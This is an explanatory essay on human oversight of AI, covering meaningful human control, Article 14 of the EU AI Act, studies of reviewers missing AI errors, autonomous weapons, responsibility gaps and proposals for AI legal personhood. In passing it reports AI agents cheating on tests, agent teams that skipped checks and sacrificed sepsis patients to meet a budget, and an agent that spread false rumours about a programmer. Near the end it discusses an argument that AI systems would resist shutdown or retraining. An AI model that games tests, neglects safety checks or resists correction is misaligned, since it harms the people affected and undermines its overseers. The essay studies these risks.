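Engineers call a person "in the loop" if a system needs that person's decision before it can act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that being in the loop does not amount to control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on helps cause what follows, but may have too little information to refuse. Even an operator with enough information may still misjudge what the machine can do. The two philosophers wanted to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that had become common in debates on autonomous weapons but had no agreed meaning.

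They started from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to help an injured neighbour has a process that does not respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person has one that belongs to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and set two conditions for it:

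- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designed, deployed or used the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

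A good record does not prove that a system meets the tracking condition, because the condition also covers situations that have not come up. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It seemed to work well, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition resembles the way people judge a drunk driver, who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but chose to drink beforehand. A pilot who has a split second to follow a collision-avoidance system may likewise have had a duty to check it before take-off. If no reasonable check would have revealed the fault, whoever designed or maintained the system is responsible. If the people who understand a system are not the people responsible for it, nobody meets the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. For example, programmers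 may know a weapon's limits but leave its use to commanders, who accept that duty but overestimate the weapon.

On this account, a person need not approve every decision. For example, a driverless car that cannot cope with pedestrians might still be under meaningful control if engineers gave it a separate lane. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is guilty even though the weapon is under control. The definition does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them, and people will disagree about both in hard cases.

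### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, used these conditions to derive four properties that engineers could work towards. One of their examples is a hiring system that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark and the software lists the successful applicants, but nobody gets an explanation of the scores.

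1. The designers state where the system can work and where it ought to, and keep it inside those limits. They call this its moral operational design domain. For the hiring system, they would have to consider the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves.
2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. The employer, the applicants and the software would need to mean the same thing by "teamwork".
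3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who may overrule the list, but cannot find out how the scores arose, has authority without the ability to use it well.
4. People who make morally important decisions about the system know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators can later trace an outcome back to those decisions.

The third property, ability, is the most demanding in practice. An organisation can give someone authority with a memo, but ability also takes time, training and information, all of which cost money.

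### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes oversight a legal requirement for the same high-risk systems that must keep logs. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the design must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
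- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

As an extra check on remote face recognition and similar systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the check disproportionate, although these authorities' mistakes can lead to an innocent person being detained. Article 14 starts to apply on the same postponed dates as the logging duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

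These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, but don't set a standard for how many errors they must catch. A trained overseer who knows about automation bias and has a stop button could satisfy every requirement and still miss most errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An experiment is needed to find out whether overseers would press the stop button at the right time, since a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

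### Policies that assumed people could do it

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) drew on research into both errors when he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world.

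Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine. Green thinks these restrictions are the easiest to evade, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. Some of the twenty let people ask for a human review afterwards, which puts the burden on someone who has already been harmed and may not know the right exists. Fourteen relied on officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven called for "meaningful" human input, but none defined it precisely.

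The evidence suggests that officials both trust automated tools too much and override them badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, mostly in harmful ways. They detain many people whom the tool recommended releasing, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Telling officials to trust these tools less would therefore not be enough, because they also need to know when to distrust them.

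Most of the studies Green reviewed concern scoring tools and older automation, but newer experiments, including two large ones on discrimination, also support the finding that people are poor at judging algorithms.

### Overseers and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would correct a biased AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

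In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources each judged 12 pairs of applicants, choosing one from every pair. Some decided alone, some with the fair AI and some with the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

That warning did not make people follow the generic AI any less than the fair one. Without AI advice, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, though most would have earned more by always following it. The researchers concluded that people were averse to the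 algorithm but still let it influence them.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed the AI much more closely. Their 528 American participants read five résumés for a job and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose both groups at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group for a well-paid job, about 90 per cent of choices favoured that group. When the AI had a milder bias, copied from real language models, the researchers found no significant difference between its choices and the participants'. Some participants who rated the advice as poor still shifted towards it.

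Several differences between the experiments may explain why one found reluctance and the other obedience. Wilson and colleagues made the applicants equally qualified, so the AI's advice was almost the only thing that separated them, and nobody lost money by following it. The European professionals had more information, including a table of their own stated preferences. In both experiments, though, the human decisions reflected the AI's bias.

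An overseer who looks at one case at a time will also struggle to spot discrimination. Choosing a qualified white applicant over an equally qualified Black one is defensible in any single case, and the bias becomes visible only in the totals. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regular monitoring of AI-assisted decisions, which an auditor with a year's results could do better than a manager reading individual résumés. Wilson and colleagues also tested whether bias could be prevented by having people take a test of unconscious associations between race and status. Those who took it before choosing applicants picked people who did not fit the stereotype about 13 per cent more often, but no single comparison was statistically significant.

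### Reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent's work requires more checking than a recommendation, because the agent may take dozens of steps to produce a result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from the result alone, and that testing before release cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do. It concludes that people have to supervise agents while the agents are working.

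*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people review finished work. The researchers gave 36 people who knew the programming language Python six tasks each and a coding agent to help. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two others, and had a defect that the checks missed in the last two. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

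Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones.

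Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant ordering a pizza, garlic puffs and fries read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Ten of 12 attempts to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes produced a wrong answer.

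The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Their explanations are still worrying, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

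People who use agents every day do more than review their work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them fellow Microsoft employees. These developers also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. When reviewing code, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. That habit would have let through every hidden defect in the experiment with programmers. The interviews cannot measure how many errors each form of oversight prevents.

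### When a reviewer adds errors

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make the results worse. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims, and the system gets 2 per cent of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer checks every claim and catches 40 per cent of the errors, which leaves 120. But the reviewer also overturns 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 errors. The office now has 218 errors, 18 more than without the reviewer.

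Modest changes to the figures reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Errors without review | Errors with review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 218 |
| Reviewer catches 60% of errors | 200 | 178 |
| Reviewer overturns 0.5% of correct decisions | 200 | 169 |
| AI is wrong in 5% of claims | 500 | 395 |
| AI is wrong in 1% of claims | 100 | 159 |
| Reviewer sees only 1,000 doubtful claims, which contain 100 of the errors | 200 | 169 |

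If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns, review reduces the number of errors when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

With the other figures unchanged, review in the example would help if the reviewer caught more than 49 per cent of errors, if the reviewer overturned fewer than 0.82 per cent of correct decisions, or if the AI were wrong in more than 2.44 per cent of claims. A reviewer who was useful when the office first bought the system could therefore become harmful as the AI improved, even while working just as carefully.

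Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. If the AI's mistakes leave families without rent money, while the reviewer's mistakes mostly pay people slightly too much, correcting 80 AI errors may justify introducing 98 new ones. At these figures, review does more good than harm if an AI error is at least about 1.23 times as harmful as a wrongly overturned decision. To test oversight, a regulator would need to know how many errors reviewers catch, how many correct decisions they overturn, and how each kind of mistake affects people.

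### Where oversight helped

Green mentions a case in which human oversight worked better. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and an evaluation found that staff were able to override many of its errors. Staff also had the details of each report, which the algorithm did not use, so they could compare its score with other evidence.

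The experiment with programmers suggests that catching errors also depends on recent failures, feedback and experience. People readily spotted a faulty result when the automatic checks failed, and they stayed more alert for a short time afterwards. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The share they caught also rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had done, though practice could explain some of that improvement. Advanced programmers caught 57 per cent of hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, but these groups had only seven and six people.

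An employer could use these findings by planting known errors among the real cases and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would keep reviewers alert and measure the share of planted errors they catch. It would also take up working hours, and the employer would have to make sure that no planted error reached a customer.

Overseers can succeed even under extreme pressure. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles than the few on his screen. Like the staff in Allegheny County, he had knowledge from outside the system that gave him reason to doubt it.

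### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the overseer is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her idea by EPIC, a network of ethnographers, a human in a complex automated system may bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure of the whole system. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

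Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Emergency braking was disabled and the system gave no alert, so avoiding a crash depended on her noticing the danger. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability about a year after the crash, MIT Technology Review reported. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

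Vasquez was partly at fault. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a person watches a machine that usually works. Uber chose to rely on one person's unbroken attention, although decades of research on automation had shown that people are bad at maintaining it. By the standard of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, she had more responsibility than she was able to fulfil.

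Green sees the same danger in government. Agencies and vendors can blame the official who had the final say instead of explaining why they chose a faulty tool. Before an agency uses a tool, he would require it to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval. This moves the main decision to people who have the time and authority to refuse, but it depends on agencies reporting honestly on systems they already want to buy.

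### The school in Minab

The pressure on overseers is greatest in war. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help the American military choose targets, helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

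People dispute how far AI contributed. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these mattered. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026), in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Next Web (June 2026) reported his remarks in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

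A human's final decision offers little protection if the human relies on the same information as the machine. If that information comes from an outdated database, an officer who checked a target against it would find no discrepancy. Pace also matters, because a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once and may have prepared targets in advance, but the Pentagon should be able to say how long someone spent reviewing this target.

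Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrated their tracking condition in 2018 with a military system that must determine whether children are present at a target. If the targeting process in Minab would have led to the same strike whether the building held soldiers or pupils, the process failed that condition, however many people approved the strike. Whether it met the tracing condition depends on whether anyone involved understood how old the intelligence was and knew they would have to answer for using it.

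### Rules for autonomous weapons

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on such weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks. Governments broadly liked the idea but never agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and vague.

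Much of the disagreement is about when a person has to decide. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, want a human to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others think commanders keep enough control if they follow existing NATO procedures when they choose and deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that commanders can exercise control before the attack, but doubt that current procedures guarantee it. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war in that place, the enemy's chances of hacking it and its operators' training, on top of the ordinary work of command.

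On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

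Such rules might not apply to a strike like the one in Minab. If a human made the final decision there, as Amodei said, Maven was an advisory system, not an autonomous weapon. Negotiators could cover advisory systems by setting standards for the human decision, such as a minimum review time or a fresh check of the intelligence, but armies that value speed will probably object. Armies are also moving ahead before the text is agreed. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, December 2026), the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. That is more than a year before the experts' deadline.

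## Responsibility gaps and the proposal to make AI a legal person

It is unfair to blame an overseer who had no realistic chance of catching an AI system's mistake. It may seem just as unfair to blame the developer, who did not foresee the mistake, or the deployer, who relied on the developer. Some lawyers and politicians have proposed to fill this responsibility gap by making the AI system itself a legal person, so that victims could sue it.

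### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has five steps.

1. People are fairly responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a description of what it will do. If it behaves as described, the operator answers for the result. If it doesn't, the manufacturer does.
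3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so nobody can write such a description in advance.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what the machine does in a particular case, so neither is fairly responsible for it.
5. Society needs these machines for tasks that fixed programs cannot handle, so it will face more and more harms for which nobody answers.

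Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. He then imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect that it would.

He did not think blameless harm was new. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and everyone shares the cost. But he feared that learning machines would make such cases much more common.

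The third step only partly fits today's AI agents. Many run on a fixed model that does not learn from use, although an agent may keep notes that change what it does later. They are hard to predict for another reason Matthias gives. A neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, so people can find out how it behaves only by testing it.

But tests can show how often a system fails, and this weakens the fourth step. Matthias dismisses statistics because they cannot rule out an error in any one case. Yet people often answer for risks that they know only as rates. A dog's owner may have to answer for a bite even if they couldn't have predicted when the dog would bite, or whom. A firm whose agent cheated in 4 per cent of test runs should expect some cheating, even if it can't predict in which tasks. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for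 selling a learning lift without proper warnings. The responsibility gap then covers only kinds of harm that no reasonable test or experience would have suggested.

He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap will require society to take on the big technology companies and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". On that view, the problem has as much to do with the power of those companies and people as with the difficulty of predicting what AI will do.

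### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that organisations were creating that gap long before machines could learn. This is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980 and Bovens later took up. A crash by a self-driving car may involve the driver, the car maker, two software suppliers, other drivers whose data improved the system, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. Each may have an honest excuse, because none alone could have foreseen or prevented the crash. AI adds more parties and makes it harder to see what each one did.

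| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash that no one person could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the people it affects | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI system's diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a decision to a public forum | A welfare agency whose software contractor can't or won't explain its errors |
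| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | A manager who sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern |

The public accountability gap arises because much of the discretion in public agencies has moved from caseworkers who met citizens in person to the programmers who turn the law into software. These programmers often work for private companies that owe the public no explanation. This problem has little to do with machines being unpredictable.

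A culpability gap frustrates victims, and people who can count on a good excuse have less reason to take care. A public that wants someone to blame may also settle on a scapegoat.

### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. A simpler argument against the gap is that people who choose to deploy something they cannot predict take on the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this for a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it kills civilians, and for a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about engineers, who have less say in such decisions. California has adopted part of this view by barring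 defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously.

This denial closes most of the culpability gap. It covers New York's officials, who left the MyCity chatbot online after learning of its errors, but not a deployer who took all reasonable care and still caused a kind of harm that nobody had expected. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller are willing to accept this remaining gap. Bridges sometimes collapse despite proper precautions, and society tolerates this if the risk was as low as the technology allowed and no one bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have settled standards for bridges but not for AI, and that experts should not decide alone how much failure the public must accept.

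The denial does less to close the other gaps. A hospital can accept the blame for a wrong diagnosis while its doctor has no idea how the system reached it. A city council can question the official who bought a faulty system, which narrows the public accountability gap, but the official may depend on the contractor for answers. The threat of blame gives managers a reason to prevent harm, but not the skill or authority to do it.

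Responsibility gaps are harder to deny in criminal law, because a conviction for a serious crime usually requires a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an AI agent that pursues a lawful goal by unlawful means and hires people online to do the physical work. One might rent a van and another collect a parcel, each thinking the job innocent. The user never asked for a crime, and the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind. Agents can already hire people through a platform called RentAHuman, where one harmless job in February 2026 was to hand a user in Barcelona a Pepsi.

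Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks. That seems harsh on the worker, who knows least about the plan and is least able to stop it. He thinks punishing the agent is impractical.

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. Some choices have no good answer, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and leaving them to a machine could spare people a heavy burden. But the hospital would still have chosen the machine, and the dead patient's family may want a person to explain that choice.

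### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical proof that the gap cannot always be closed. They consider loops in which people and AI agents react to one another, such as a doctor who follows a system's advice while the system adapts to the doctor's choices. They set four requirements for sharing out responsibility:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
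- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent does things its supervisor would have been unlikely to choose. The other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop. Under the model's assumptions, no member of the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of *n* members, the shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). They cannot reach 1 if

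Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can take a share of at most 0.3. The shares then total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Better audits would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous.

The theorem may affect few systems. In the paper's examples, a hospital system scores 0.175 and a group of trading agents 0.621, both below the threshold. In a third example, officials review AI-written policy drafts but the AI does not react to the officials, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply. The researchers tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which shows that the mathematics is consistent. Nobody has yet measured this kind of autonomy in a working system.

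The requirement about foresight is the least convincing. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins it and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee only a one-in-six chance of death. Under this requirement, his share of the responsibility therefore cannot exceed a sixth, and nobody else can take the rest. Most people would hold him fully responsible because he chose to impose the risk, so the four requirements fail even in a case that involves no AI.

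The model also leaves out the people whom the simple denial blames, namely the developer who built the agents and the manager who connected them. For the outcomes in question, only members of the loop can receive a share of responsibility. The proof takes the behaviour of everyone in the loop as given, although the developer and the manager did much to determine it.

Finally, courts can hold several people each liable for the whole of a harm, so the shares need not add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their impossibility result no longer holds if a group's joint contribution counts. Their theorem is a good reason not to divide blame in proportion to foresight, but it does not show that nobody can answer for what a highly autonomous system does, since a court could still hold the organisation responsible as a whole.

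### Teams of AI agents

The problem of many hands can also arise among AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with one manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model. One task was to build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

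The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, that would cost $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents sacrificed more patients for the sake of the budget than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models.

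The researchers had another AI model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Many kept to their own part of the job. The average difference across all the models was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these behaviours.

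Several obvious remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The best remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. Doing both brought teams back to the level of single agents.

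The explanation was less well supported on another task, in which a news recommender had to trade off misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest difference on that task, 3 points. The same behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one model. The study also included no models from other developers.

An AI agent that ignores a fault is not morally responsible for it, but the study's finding affects which people are responsible. A company that has read the study can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen the danger. It can also appoint a safety lead with a few lines of instructions, and if it doesn't, someone at the company can be held responsible for that.

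### Making the machine pay

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

Electronic personhood never became law. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a Commission expert group that cautioned against it in 2019, and Parliament itself called it unnecessary in 2020. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, no AI system had legal personhood as of November 2026.

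A legal person need not resemble a human being. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) draws on the legal theorist Visa Kurki, who describes personhood as a bundle of rights, duties and capacities that lawmakers can combine in different ways. A bundle for AI might include little more than the ability to own a fund and be sued.

Roman law had something similar in the *peculium*, property that a master let a slave manage. People who did business with the slave could generally claim against the master only up to the value of that property. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) repeats a description of the *peculium* as a "proto-limited liability company", but adds that the law of slavery is hardly the best argument for doing the same with AI.

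In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied to the Parliament that electronic persons would shield the people behind them. Bryson and Theodorou's later comparison with shell companies comes from this paper. Suppose a delivery company makes each of its robots a legal person with $20,000 in its own account, and withdraws the robot's earnings every week. If one robot cripples a pedestrian and a court awards her $2 million, she collects only $20,000. The company keeps its profits and has little reason to buy better brakes. Compulsory insurance could pay her in full, but a legislature can require the company to insure its robots without making them persons.

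A similar problem arose with the International Tin Council, a body that governments had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and English courts ruled that the Council alone owed its debts because it was a separate legal person. Its creditors therefore had no claim in court against the governments that had run it.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan considers personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. She argues that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without such an officeholder, and a new legal status would not supply one. A well-funded electronic person could pay for the harm, but it would not explain a diagnosis or make an engineer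 more careful.

### Rights as a safety measure

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend limited rights for AI on different grounds in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider future AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people cannot reliably control. Under current law, people may switch off such a system, retrain it or take whatever it produces. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to strike first.

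Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The scores below are invented to show how it works, with the humans' result first:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and score 1 when they could have scored 3 by keeping the peace. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that the two sides could trade. If years of trade were worth another 10 to each side, lasting peace would be worth 13 and a surprise attack 5. Each side would then do best to keep the peace if it expected the other to do so, but it would still do best to attack if it expected an attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

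Owning property would give a machine with goals something to lose, even if it could not suffer. But wealth would also make the machine more powerful, and trade would stop restraining it once it could gain more by force than by trading.

The two proposals concern different kinds of machines. A delivery robot has an owner who can pay for the harm it causes, and making the robot a legal person would help that owner avoid liability. This objection is weaker for the systems that Salib and Goldstein describe, because no owner controls them.

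O'Keefe et al. (2025) suggest a middle option, which is to treat AI agents as actors with legal duties, above all a duty to refuse unlawful instructions. An agent can have such duties without owning anything, but a person would still have to answer for any breach.

### States that have ruled it out

Some American states have rejected AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment. An Ohio bill from 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, preventing them from marrying, owning property or managing companies, and leaving people responsible for the harm AI causes. By contrast, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, thinks courts will have to consider what status AI deserves as its abilities approach or exceed those of humans.

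These laws keep liability with people, but there may be a way round them. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the law professor Shawn Bayern, who argues that American statutes already let a company bind itself, through its operating agreement, to an algorithm's decisions. The company would be the legal person, but software would run it. Refusing to recognise AI as a person may not prevent this, though Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers might.

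### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph at Harvard look to the way medieval English law treated animals, which also act unpredictably and cannot pay for damage. Their "canine agentic framework" sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and how domesticated, meaning how far they respond to someone who can answer for them. Farrar and Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) give examples of the four classes:

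| Class | Danger | Responsible owner | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | The MyCity chatbot; Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI; driverless cars; a system that prioritises emergency patients |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have altered; an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
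| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

Pomeranian owners pay for their dogs' mistakes, and pit bull owners also face closer regulation. Medieval communities mostly tolerated foxes and killed wolves.

Medieval law also restricted the animals themselves. Under the Charter of the Forest of 1217, which Weinstock's group has studied, officials inspected dogs in the royal forests every three years. Each dog had to have three claws cut from its forefoot to stop it chasing deer, and the owner paid three shillings if this had not been done. The rule combined a design limit with a fine for the owner. Medieval courts on the Continent put vicious dogs and murderous pigs on trial, as Legal History Miscellany (2018) describes, and in effect treated them as persons. This was less practical, because hanging one animal probably did not deter others.

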